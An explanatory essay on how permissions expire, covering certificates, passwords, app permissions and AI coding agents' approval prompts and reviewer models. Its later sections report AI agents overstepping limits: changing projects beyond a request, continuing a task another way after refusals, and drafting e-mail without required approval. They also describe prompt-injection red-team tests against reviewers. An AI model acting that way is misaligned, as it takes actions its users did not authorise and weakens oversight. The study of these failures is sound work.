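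Staff can stop a drug by mistake while renewing it. Health PEI, Prince Edward Island's health service, warned of this in *Unintentional Discontinuation of Medication Orders* (2023), a safety notice issued after an incident with an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. The notice advised using the "Renew" command, which copies the duration and stop type of the previous order. This saves time, but an unsuitable duration will also carry over unless somebody changes it.

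An early lapse is safer when people notice it quickly. If a nurse removes a catheter too soon, the patient can't urinate, so staff find out within hours and can put it back. But a patient who misses a preventive drug may feel well for weeks. The case for letting orders end automatically is therefore much stronger for catheters than for drugs, where a hospital needs somebody to check which orders are about to end.

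### From the bedside to the waiver

A waiver can expire while the equipment stays as it is, and the same happens in medicine. Nursing home residents often receive antibiotics through a catheter in a vein, which they no longer need when the course ends. In *Failure of timely removal of central and peripheral venous catheters*, 80% of residents still had the catheter after the day their antibiotics finished, and the average excess was 6.8 days. The end date was known in advance, but nothing linked it to the removal. NewYork-Presbyterian's software alerts nurses when a patient has a catheter without a valid order. The equivalent in a plant would be a daily comparison of the bypasses in the control system with the permits in force.

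Other organisations could also copy the authority given to nurses. A plant could agree a short list of acceptable reasons for a bypass and let any qualified technician remove one that no longer has such a reason. This would work best where a mistake is easy to reverse. *Trial-Off-Catheter (TOC) protocol at Yishun community hospital* (Chng, Doctor and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff in Singapore succeeded in removing 77% of the catheters they tried to remove. A 23% failure rate is tolerable when staff can put the catheter back. An IT department could test whether an access right is still needed by suspending it for a week and restoring it on request, but a plant can't safely test the need for a relief valve by taking it out of service.

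The catheter results are less useful for waivers that require difficult judgement. A nurse can check a few criteria in a minute, but a manager reviewing access rights often can't tell what a right allows. Removing a catheter is also a small decision, whereas ending a waiver can stop a factory or break software that a supplier has built around it. Patients usually go home within days, which limits the exposure even if every review fails, while a waiver on equipment has no natural end.

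The results of daily catheter reviews depend partly on a ward's routines and staffing. Meddings discusses a hospital where a daily review, with nurses prompting doctors, reduced both catheter use and infections. Nurses and doctors on those wards already talked at each patient's bedside every day, so the review became one more item in that conversation. She warns that daily review may do less where nobody has settled when it happens or who speaks to whom. Looking after an incontinent patient without a catheter also takes more of a nurse's time, so a nurse with too many patients has a reason to leave the catheter in, even with the authority to remove it.

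## Certificates, passwords and app permissions that expire automatically

A ward can review its catheters only as often as its nurses have time, but software can handle renewals automatically, so its owners can set terms of days or hours. Many web certificates already work this way. Other programs make staff change their passwords every three months, or remove an app's access to the camera when the user stops opening it. These programs seldom miss a date, unlike OPM, which often did, but some remove most of the exposure and others remove very little.

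### What a web certificate asserts

When a browser opens a bank's website, it has to confirm that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank's server holds a secret number, its private key, and can prove that it has it without revealing it. A certificate is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to the bank's domain name, and it has start and end dates. Certificate authorities, organisations that browser makers trust, issue these statements.

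A certificate authority runs a short check before it issues a certificate. When a server requests one, the authority sends back a random number, which the server puts in the domain's address records or on a page of the site. The authority looks for the number there before signing. This shows that the applicant controlled the domain on that day, but the certificate then remains valid for months.

A certificate for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, goes stale when the facts behind it change before its end date. In *Stale TLS Certificates*, Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) studied the changes that leave an outsider able to impersonate a site. An owner may sell a domain and keep the old key. A company may leave a hosting service that still has the key to its certificate. Somebody may steal the key or publish it by accident. A fraudster could even register an attractive domain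 name, get a 13-month certificate for it, return the name for a refund and then impersonate the next owner's site.

An authority can revoke a certificate early, but that helps only if browsers check for revocation. When Ma and colleagues wrote, Chrome and Edge did not do so for ordinary sites' certificates. Firefox and Safari did, but they usually connected anyway if they got no response, so an attacker who could intercept the connection could defeat the check by blocking the response. Mozilla has since added a check to Firefox that uses a list stored on the user's computer. Expiry requires no outside response, because the browser compares the certificate's end date with the computer's clock.

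### How much exposure shorter certificates would remove

Ma and colleagues collected about five billion certificates from public logs and looked for stale ones, meaning those still valid after the facts they certified had changed. They compared the certificates with registration records for .com and .net domains, lists of revoked certificates, and three months of daily scans that showed which sites had left Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites and manages certificates for its customers. They then recalculated how long each certificate would have stayed stale under a 90-day maximum lifetime instead of the 398 days browsers then allowed.

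| Why the certificate went stale | New cases per day | Median time left to run | Stale days removed by a 90-day limit | Stale certificates removed by a 90-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The domain changed owner | 2,593 | 90 days | 86.7% | Up to 56% |
| The site left Cloudflare | 9,495 | 300 days | 75.3% | Up to 49.5% |
| Somebody stole or exposed the key | 493 | 398 days | 75.2% | About 1% |

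The rows cover different years, and the second covers only one company, so the counts are minimums and can't be used to rank the causes. The 1% figure is so low because nearly all the recorded key thefts happened within 90 days of the certificate being issued. A shorter-lived certificate would still have gone stale, but for less time. More than 65% of the recorded thefts came from a single breach at GoDaddy, a web host.

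The formula for extra life predicts similar reductions. If the old owner can never renew (d = 1), the extra life is half a term, so cutting the term from 398 days to 90 removes 77% of it. For a 215-day limit, the formula gives a 46% reduction, and the simulation gave 36% to 45%. Both assume that nobody renews a stale certificate. Automation can make this assumption less accurate, because a program may renew a certificate a week before the domain is sold, when an owner planning the sale would probably not bother to renew by hand.

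There is less evidence from actual changes to the maximum certificate term. Browsers cut it from 825 days to 398 in September 2020, yet the average stale period after a domain changed hands rose between 2019 and 2020 and then stayed level. This is weak evidence against shorter terms, because the registration records stop in July 2021, when many certificates issued under the old limit were still valid. The number of stale certificates also kept growing, partly because more websites were adopting certificates.

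None of this evidence measures impersonation. In a random sample of 100,000 domains that had changed hands, Ma and colleagues found that about 1% had links to malware or phishing while the old certificate was still valid. According to the Internet Society's summary of the study, it is unknown whether anyone used those certificates in an attack.

### A falling limit and a fresh check

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the rules for public certificates. Ma and colleagues presented the study to the Forum in October 2024, and six months later its members voted for much shorter terms. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 authorities voted in favour, five abstained and none objected. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour too. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, sets out the agreed steps:

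| Certificate issued | Longest term |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The 200-day limit therefore applies in late 2026, although certificates issued just before the change can stay valid until April 2027. Some organisations will adopt shorter limits sooner. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025), the lifetime of the university's certificates will drop to 90 days on 31 December 2026 because of how its supplier is applying a Google Chrome policy.

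The ballot also limits how long an authority can rely on an earlier check of the domain. Under the old rules an authority could issue a 398-day certificate based on a check that was already 398 days old, so by the certificate's last day the check could be 796 days old. By 2029 certificates will last at most 47 days and authorities will be able to reuse a check for only 10, so the oldest possible check will be 57 days old. The maximum age of a check falls by a factor of 14, compared with about eight for the certificate's term.

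Renewal will then mean a new test nearly every time. A former owner fails it because they can't put the random number in records they no longer control, and no tired approver can let the request through anyway. The test also takes little work, which justifies a short term. By the square-root rule for the best term, cutting the term from 398 days to 47 is worthwhile if each renewal takes about one seventy-second as much work as before. If a manual renewal took an hour, an automated one would have to take no more than 50 seconds of work.

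When a certificate is renewed, the authority checks the domain but not whether the private key is new. Ayrey and Leon, of the company Truffle Security, found widely used software that reuses the same private key for one certificate after another. If a thief has copied that key, the renewed certificate works for the thief as well as for the owner. The 75% saving for stolen keys therefore depends on each renewal using a new key, which a site's administrator can arrange.

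Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026), in *Private Key Leaks*, matched keys leaked online with certificates in the public logs. daily.dev's *2,622 valid certificates exposed* summarises what appears to be the same project, by Google and the security company GitGuardian. In September 2025, 2,622 certificates with leaked keys were still valid. The researchers sent 4,300 e-mails to 600 organisations, and only 9% replied. They then contacted the certificate authorities, and by January 2026 only 84 of the certificates remained valid, though some of the others had probably expired rather than been revoked. That so few owners replied shows why an end date is useful even for certificates that somebody could revoke.

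*Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) deals with hosting platforms that create and store their customers' keys. The platform may keep a working certificate after the customer has moved the site elsewhere, and the customer can't delete the key because it never held it. Until the certificate expires, the customer has to trust its former platform, even if it left because of distrust.

### When nobody renews

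If a renewal fails, the browser shows a warning page and most visitors leave. In December 2018 an expired certificate in software from Ericsson, a maker of network equipment, cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain for most of a day. Microsoft Teams went down for several hours in February 2020 because Microsoft had let a certificate expire. Encryption Consulting, which sells certificate management, claims that 72% of organisations had a certificate-related outage in the past 12 months, but doesn't show where the figure comes from.

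Shorter terms make this worse for anyone who renews by hand. A company with 500 certificates whose staff miss 1% of renewals would have about five lapses a year with 398-day terms and about 39 with 47-day terms. The Forum's members expect automation to solve this. They also point out that the rules already require authorities to revoke some faulty certificates within 24 hours, so site owners should always have been able to replace one in a day.

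TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority that abstained from the vote, thought the step from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. In a statement quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, it warned that sites that fail to automate might give up encryption. They have a reason to, because browsers show a much more alarming warning for an expired certificate than for no certificate. A site that went back to unencrypted pages would be less safe than one with an expired certificate.

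An end date can also switch off a safeguard without anyone noticing. Equifax, an American credit agency, had a device that needed a valid certificate to decrypt network traffic and look for intruders. When the certificate expired, the device let traffic through without inspecting it, which is the opposite of what a security team would choose. Thieves were in the system for about eleven weeks in 2017 and took the records of some 147 million people. Equifax discovered them on the day its staff installed a new certificate.

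Expiry also works only if someone enforces it. *Missed Opportunities* (2022), a survey of industrial devices on the internet, counted 3,062 hosts that relied on expired certificates, including 38% of the hosts that used one common protocol. Unless these hosts have no clients left, the machines that connect to them are not checking the date, so the expired certificates still act as standing permissions.

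### Passwords that changed without getting safer

For decades, security departments made people change their passwords every few months so that anyone who had stolen a password would be locked out. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, using records from the University of North Carolina, which required a change every three months and suspended the accounts of people who didn't comply.

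The university gave the researchers 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts. They unscrambled at least one password in 7,936 of these accounts and could use 7,752 for the test. For each account, they took a known old password and tried to work out a later one by making small edits to it. Someone with "tar!heel1" might move on to "tar!heel2", and someone with "$steve27" to "27$steve". They used four fifths of the accounts to find the most common edits, then tried those first on the remaining fifth.

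The program found the later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average. That result applies to a thief who has a copy of something the password protects, such as an encrypted file, and can guess without limit. A thief at a login page gets only a few tries. Using the 50 most successful edits, the program broke into 17% of accounts, and those took fewer than five guesses on average. With a strict limit of five guesses, it broke into 13%.

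The test leaves out accounts for which the researchers had cracked no usable password, and the owners of those accounts may have chosen new passwords more carefully. If every one of those accounts had resisted, a forced change would still have failed to shut out a determined thief in about 31% of accounts, rather than 41%. People also tended to repeat such edits. Among those who had already made one, the program found a later password 63% of the time.

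Stricter rules about password strength might not help. In the fifth of accounts with the weakest passwords, a new password could be worked out from the old one 54% of the time. The rate fell to 22% in the next fifth, but was between 40% and 44% in the three strongest fifths. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have worked hard on one good password don't want to invent another. They also report an anecdote about a user who changed his password repeatedly until his favourite dropped out of the system's history, then went back to it.

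Forced changes might still frustrate a thief who is guessing from scratch. Chiasson and van Oorschot, in *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies*, calculated how much. Suppose an attacker can try every possible password in a year. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it. If it changes every quarter, to something random, the attacker covers a quarter of the possibilities each time and has to start again. The chance of success over the year is

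1 − (3/4)⁴ = 68%.

An attacker who can try every possible password in a year has at least about a 63% chance of success, however often the password changes. An attacker who can try only a tenth of the possibilities would succeed 10% of the time without changes and 9.6% with them. The calculation overstates the benefit of changing passwords because it assumes that people choose each new one at random.

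*User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*, a survey of American workers by Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues, suggests that the harm is also modest. People who had to change their passwords did not report doing anything that would make the new passwords much weaker, but the new passwords were probably no stronger. The survey relies on people's own accounts, whereas Zhang and colleagues had the actual passwords.

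The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance covers government systems and is followed by many companies, no longer supports periodic password changes. Its earlier edition said that organisations "should not" require them. A copy of the agency's FAQ, in cnblogs' *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, explains that people pick weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to change them, and that small edits to an old password give "a false sense of security". The current edition, NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, strengthens the wording to "shall not", but requires organisations to force a change if there is evidence that somebody else has the password.

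The old rule failed because renewal only established that the new password differed from previous ones, not that nobody else knew it. A thief could even renew the password by logging in and choosing a new one. NIST's rule is a form of event-based expiry, in which a password expires when there are signs that someone else knows it.

Password expiry had the useful side effect of suspending abandoned accounts. At the University of North Carolina, a person who had left and forgotten the account would not change the password, so the university suspended the account within about three months. An organisation that follows NIST's advice against routine password expiry needs another way to close unused accounts.

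### Permissions that lapse through disuse

Since Android 11, which Google released in 2020, an app that the phone's owner hasn't opened for a few months loses its access to things like location, contacts and the camera. If the owner opens it again, the app has to ask again. Google began extending the rule to phones with older versions of Android in December 2021.

Google said in May 2021 that Android had reset the permissions of more than 8.5 million unused apps in two weeks. That is a good measure of how many permissions people leave behind, but not of harm, because it doesn't show how many of those apps were still collecting data. The rule also doesn't affect apps that people still open, so a torch app that reads its owner's contacts keeps that permission for as long as the owner uses it.

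Expiry has to depend on when the owner last used the app. An app that tracks somebody's location all day uses its permission constantly, so a rule based on the app's own activity would never end it. Websites that send notifications pose the same problem. In October 2025 Google announced that Chrome would withdraw notification permission from sites that send many notifications and rarely get a response from the user. It said that people respond to fewer than 1% of all notifications. In its tests the change greatly reduced the number of notifications and barely changed total clicks.

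Google gave no detailed figures and was judging its own product. Clicks are also an imperfect measure, since a reminder can be useful to someone who only reads it. But the test measures the nuisance directly, and a mistake does little harm because Chrome tells users what it has removed and lets them restore it.

### Asking the owner again

Some Mac programs, such as those for remote support, can record everything on the screen. Owners used to grant this permission once, but in test versions of macOS Sequoia in the summer of 2024, Apple added a weekly prompt asking whether to let each program continue. After users and developers complained, Apple made the prompt monthly before the release that September. A month later, it reduced the prompts again for programs that people use regularly.

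Somebody with five such programs would have answered about 260 prompts a year under the weekly rule and 60 under the monthly one. Each prompt showed the program's name and what it could do, but not whether it had recorded anything since the last prompt, so the owner had no new facts to base a decision on. Some users found the file where the Mac stored approval dates and published ways to set those dates far into the future.

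There are two good arguments for the prompt. First, it might be the only warning for a victim whose jealous partner installed the recording program, though a partner with access to the computer could probably use the same trick with the file. Second, Apple exempted programs that let the user pick a window through the system menu, so the prompts pushed developers towards a safer design. Apple has not reported how many people withdrew a permission when asked, which would show whether the prompt works.

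The iPhone has a better version of the same idea. Since 2019 it has occasionally reminded owners that an app is following their location in the background and shown them a map of the places the app has recorded, which gives them a reason to reconsider the permission.

### Administrator rights by the hour

A system administrator can read every file, create accounts and switch off alarms, so a thief who takes over the administrator's account can do the same. Many companies now give administrators ordinary rights by default and grant the powerful ones temporarily. In Microsoft's cloud service, the administrator asks to activate a role, and the company can require a reason, a second proof of identity or a colleague's approval. The role ends after a set time of up to 24 hours. Amazon's cloud service can issue credentials that expire automatically after between 15 minutes and 12 hours.

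Access is harder to withdraw when a system checks a person's rights only at sign-in. On a Windows computer, someone removed from the administrators' group keeps administrator rights in any session that is already open. Microsoft has partly fixed this by making the sign-in ticket expire when the temporary membership does.

Time-limited rights reduce the number of powerful accounts open to a thief at any time. Suppose 50 administrators each need their rights for two hours a week. With permanent rights, all 50 accounts are always exposed. If rights expire after two hours, the average is 0.6, and if they expire after eight hours and are used once a week, it is 2.4. But a thief who controls an administrator's computer can wait until the administrator next receives rights, or request them. If the system grants every request that comes with a typed reason, the thief can get the rights by typing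 a plausible one.

Figures on the benefits come mostly from companies that sell these systems, and they don't measure the effect of expiry itself. Avecto, which sold software for limiting administrator rights, reported that removing those rights would have reduced the danger from 94% of the critical flaws Microsoft announced in 2016. That figure counts flaws rather than attacks, and it compares having the rights with never having them, not with having them temporarily. Microsoft reported in 2023 that cloud accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held, which shows how many permissions could be removed but not what removing them would prevent.

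Google's engineers came closer to measuring an effect when they estimated, in a 2020 book, that about 13% of the outages they examined could have been prevented or reduced if people had changed live systems only through automatic checks, with direct access kept for emergencies. The estimate is the company's own and covers accidents, not thefts, and most of the benefit may come from the automatic checks rather than the limits on access. A better study would switch some teams to temporary access rights before others and compare how far intruders got in staged attacks.

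### What the renewal has to test

| Permission | What creates the risk | What the deadline tests |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a domain that has changed hands | A stranger can pose as the new owner | Who controls the domain now |
| Certificate with a stolen key | The thief has the key | Nothing about the key, unless it has to change |
| Password | Somebody else knows it | Whether the new one differs from the old |
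| Unused app | The app can collect data for no benefit | Whether the owner still opens it |
| Screen recording | The program records without the owner's knowledge | Whether the owner clicks to allow it |
| Temporary administrator rights | A thief controls the account | Whether somebody asks, plus any second proof of identity |

An average detection rate hides this difference, as it did the difference between obvious and obscure permissions. If a renewal doesn't test for a risk, d is zero and a shorter term doesn't reduce that risk.

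Suppose a company has 100 dangerous permissions. Its yearly renewal catches 80 of them the first time and can't detect the other 20, which last five years until their holders leave. The 80 add up to 40 years of exposure, half a year each on average, and the 20 add up to 100. Monthly renewals would cut the first figure to about 3 years but not change the second, so the total would fall by only 26% for twelve times as many renewals. If the company instead kept yearly renewals and added a check that caught half of the remaining hidden cases each time, the exposure from those 20 would fall to 30 years at most, and the total would halve.

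## How people approve AI agents' requests and how long the approvals last

Phone and certificate permissions cover something definite, such as a camera or a domain name. An AI agent chooses its actions while it works, so its user can't list them in advance. A language model picks each action, and ordinary software performs it and returns the result to the model, until the user's task is finished. Coding agents, which write and test software, can change files and run commands on the user's computer, so a bad command could delete a week's work or publish a password. Their makers therefore have the software ask the user before some actions.

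### One request, four answers

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a fault in a shop's website. In manual mode, the agent can read the project's files freely but needs approval to change them and to run most commands. After correcting the code, it tries to run the project's tests, and a prompt appears. The example prompt in Anthropic's current documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test` and four options. The developer can approve the command once, approve it and stop being asked about commands of that kind, approve it and switch to a mode in which a model reviews later actions, or refuse.

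A developer can stop the prompts with one keypress in the middle of other work, which saves a rule in the project's settings. The rule is a standing permission for any command that begins with `npm test`, in every future session on that project. An older edition of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* documentation describes such an approval as permanent. The rule consists of a tool's name and a text pattern, and has no field for an end date, a reason or the name of the person who approved it.

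What an approval rule allows can change even if its wording stays the same. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's files define as the tests, so the approved command may do something quite different if a person or the agent edits those files. Approving a longer command can also save up to five separate rules at once.

The prompt lets developers approve a command permanently but refuse it only once, so those who object to a command may have to refuse it repeatedly. They can write a lasting ban, but only in the settings.

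Approval to change files lasts only until the session ends, which is a form of event-based expiry. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar arrangement in its coding agent, Codex, where a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. How much protection this gives depends on what counts as the end of a session. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, new sessions did not inherit folder access, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and kept their access when reopened. The researchers found no way to withdraw that access permanently except through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

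| Product | What the user approves | When the approval ends |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | One action | After the action |
| Claude Code | Changes to files | When the session ends |
| Claude Code | A kind of command, without further prompts | When somebody deletes the rule |
| Codex | One action | After the action |
| Codex | A type of action | When the session ends |
| Claude Cowork (June 2026) | Access to a folder | It remains in that session, even if the user reopens it later |

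None of these approvals has an expiry date. Research prototypes are not much better. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it. Two of those six allowed this only between sessions. Two other systems turned users' decisions into lasting rules with no way to undo them.

### Approval rates and saved rules

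Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Neither post explains how Anthropic calculated its figure, so the difference may not reflect a change in behaviour.

As with renewals, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably harmless. Anthropic's better evidence against carelessness is that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they evidently will say no, at least when they have something substantial to read. But users can also reject a plan over taste or detail, so some of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety.

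Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command at all, and that another 43% had rules that amount to the same thing, such as permission to run any Python program. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly half have given the agent almost unlimited permission, or only of those with a rule, in which case about a quarter have.

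Some growth is expected when rules have no end date. A developer who writes one rule in March and forgets it is still counted in June, so the share can rise even if people create rules no faster than before. Without figures for how old the rules are or when the agent last used them, nobody outside the company can tell how many are obsolete.

Anthropic also says that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a command. Experience seems to make users more willing to skip prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users gave the agent more freedom. The share of automatic sessions doesn't show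 whether experienced users have learned which tasks are safe or are tired of the prompts.

### What developers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and the same person might read a request to delete files carefully but approve a request to run tests by default.

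Of the respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring because the requests kept looking alike. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, read nothing.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or deadlines instead of a settled preference. Some systems use past approvals to learn which requests to grant automatically, so a developer who clicks "yes" forty times in a hurry could lead such a system to approve similar requests without checking with them. The study supports this possibility, but it can't show how many approvals people would take back if they had time to think. It relies on self-reports, and its volunteers came from professional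 contacts and online communities, where people with strong opinions about agents are more likely to respond.

Among respondents, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% said they did so for unexpected requests. Most (81.3%) were more willing to approve access that was clearly limited in scope. But an agent can stay within its permission and still do more than its user wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too.

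Refusing also worked less well than people expected. Another interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which stopped asking but continued the task another way. He couldn't tell whether the new method respected his refusals. Agents often look for a safer route after a refusal, as their makers intend. But if the developer meant "leave this alone" and the software recorded only "don't run this command", the refusal covers much less than he thinks.

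### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested how well people's approvals work in a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

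Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to the model that reviews actions in its auto mode, and the model blocked 937, or 89%. The model blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that the model allowed. Both allowed 110 dangerous commands.

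The decline from 17% to 5% suggests that repeated prompts tire people, though testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The early figure is more worrying, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even after few prompts. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the failure.

People might do better on their own projects, where a deleted file would be their own loss. They might also do worse with a deadline and no researcher watching. The trial doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, or how often the model blocked such commands. Without the second figure, the 89% is hard to judge, because a filter that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

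Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial because developers chose their own mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of harm. If the safety systems flag sessions in which auto mode blocked something, the auto mode group would contain many sessions where nothing went wrong, lowering its percentage.

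### People who wrote their own rules

Rules that people write before the work starts might avoid the problem of tired reviewers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, including e-mails, a trip to the airport and some purchases. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, meaning nobody had asked for them, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

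Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Asked about everything | Model screens first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
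| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules got the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the assistant then asked to do something they hadn't requested, they approved it 133 times out of 199. Another 15 such actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule, so people had personally approved about nine in ten of the unrequested actions that went ahead.

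The rule-writers' higher approval rate could partly come from selection, since people who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, leaving more permissive people to answer. But the total in the table includes everything that "never" rules blocked, and the rule-writers still stopped less overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than the group that was asked about everything. The gap of about 15 points between the rule-writers and the group with the model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended, though the original sample gave similar results.

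Some of the overreach was trivial, such as phoning the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everybody allowed. Without that action, the approval rates fall to about 32%, 40% and 61%, but the order of the groups stays the same. Before the day began, participants had said which actions the assistant should never take. An "ask" rule later brought 56 of these actions back to them, and they approved 24. An approval at the prompt was therefore a poor guide to what the same person had wanted earlier, as Salerno and colleagues would predict. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, because the whole day involved at most 18 decisions.

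The study can't show why writing rules made people more permissive. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the danger, or the harmless-looking wording of a specific request may have outweighed a general worry. All three groups reported feeling highly in control. The data and money were imaginary. The categories were also broad, so choosing "never" could have blocked useful actions. But for private information, every action in the simulated day was overreach, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask".

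Even the worst group of these participants stopped far more bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. The mix of requests probably explains much of the difference, as it did for the students who reviewed access rights. Over a third of the actions in the simulated day were overreach, so participants had reason to expect trouble, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Real developers' situation is much closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

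### When a model makes the decision

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. In this mode a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It doesn't review edits within the project, because the user can usually undo them.

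The review starts with a quick yes-or-no check that deliberately blocks too much. In tests, it stopped 8.5% of harmless actions from real work by Anthropic's staff. Anything it flags goes to a slower second check, which cuts that figure to 0.4% but also lets more dangerous actions through. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages it has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve something, a protection that NASA's waiver reviewers lacked.

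Auto mode suspends the broadest saved rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they could let dangerous commands bypass the review. The rules stay in the settings, though, and take effect again when the developer switches to another mode.

In the earlier post, Anthropic tested the reviewing model on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and the model missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Sometimes it relied on the approval of a similar action earlier in the session, a faster form of the risk drift seen at NASA.

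Anthropic said then that the model was better for people who had switched off the prompts, but arguably worse for those who read each one carefully. Its later trial suggests that few people read them carefully. The company still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

Outside firms have also tested the system at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. It also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate set that Anthropic never saw. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

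Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in material they read while working. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks, or about two in 2,160, succeeded against the same models without a reviewer, so the test shows almost nothing about the reviewer's effect on Claude. The effect was clearer with Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks (roughly 137) succeeded with full access and 5.83% (roughly 42) succeeded with OpenAI's reviewer switched on. The reviewer therefore stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

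Codex can act without asking inside a restricted area called the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that reviews Codex's requests to leave it. OpenAI reports that, in a sample of its own staff's work from March 2026, this reviewer approved 99.1% of such requests and 99.93% of all actions went ahead. These figures imply that about one action in 13 needed to leave the sandbox. In a post about the feature, OpenAI says that sessions stop to ask a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

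A 99.1% approval rate shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests, but not that it is safe. OpenAI tested safety on artificial cases because its own staff's work contains too few dangerous actions. Yan cites a harder test, AmPermBench, which uses deliberately ambiguous instructions. Automated permission systems taking that test missed some actions that went beyond the user's authority.

Users may not know that a model is deciding whether an action needs their approval. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot still created a draft e-mail without asking. When they asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, by contrast, they had to approve every action that a permission covered and could not approve anything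 in advance.

Using a model to filter requests leaves people fewer to read, but it isn't clear that they read them better. In Yan's experiment, the model sent all seven overreaching actions to participants and approved eight of the harmless ones itself, which cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10. Participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than people who had to check everything. A reduction from hundreds of prompts to two or three might have a different effect, but the study didn't test that.

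### Would more frequent prompts help?

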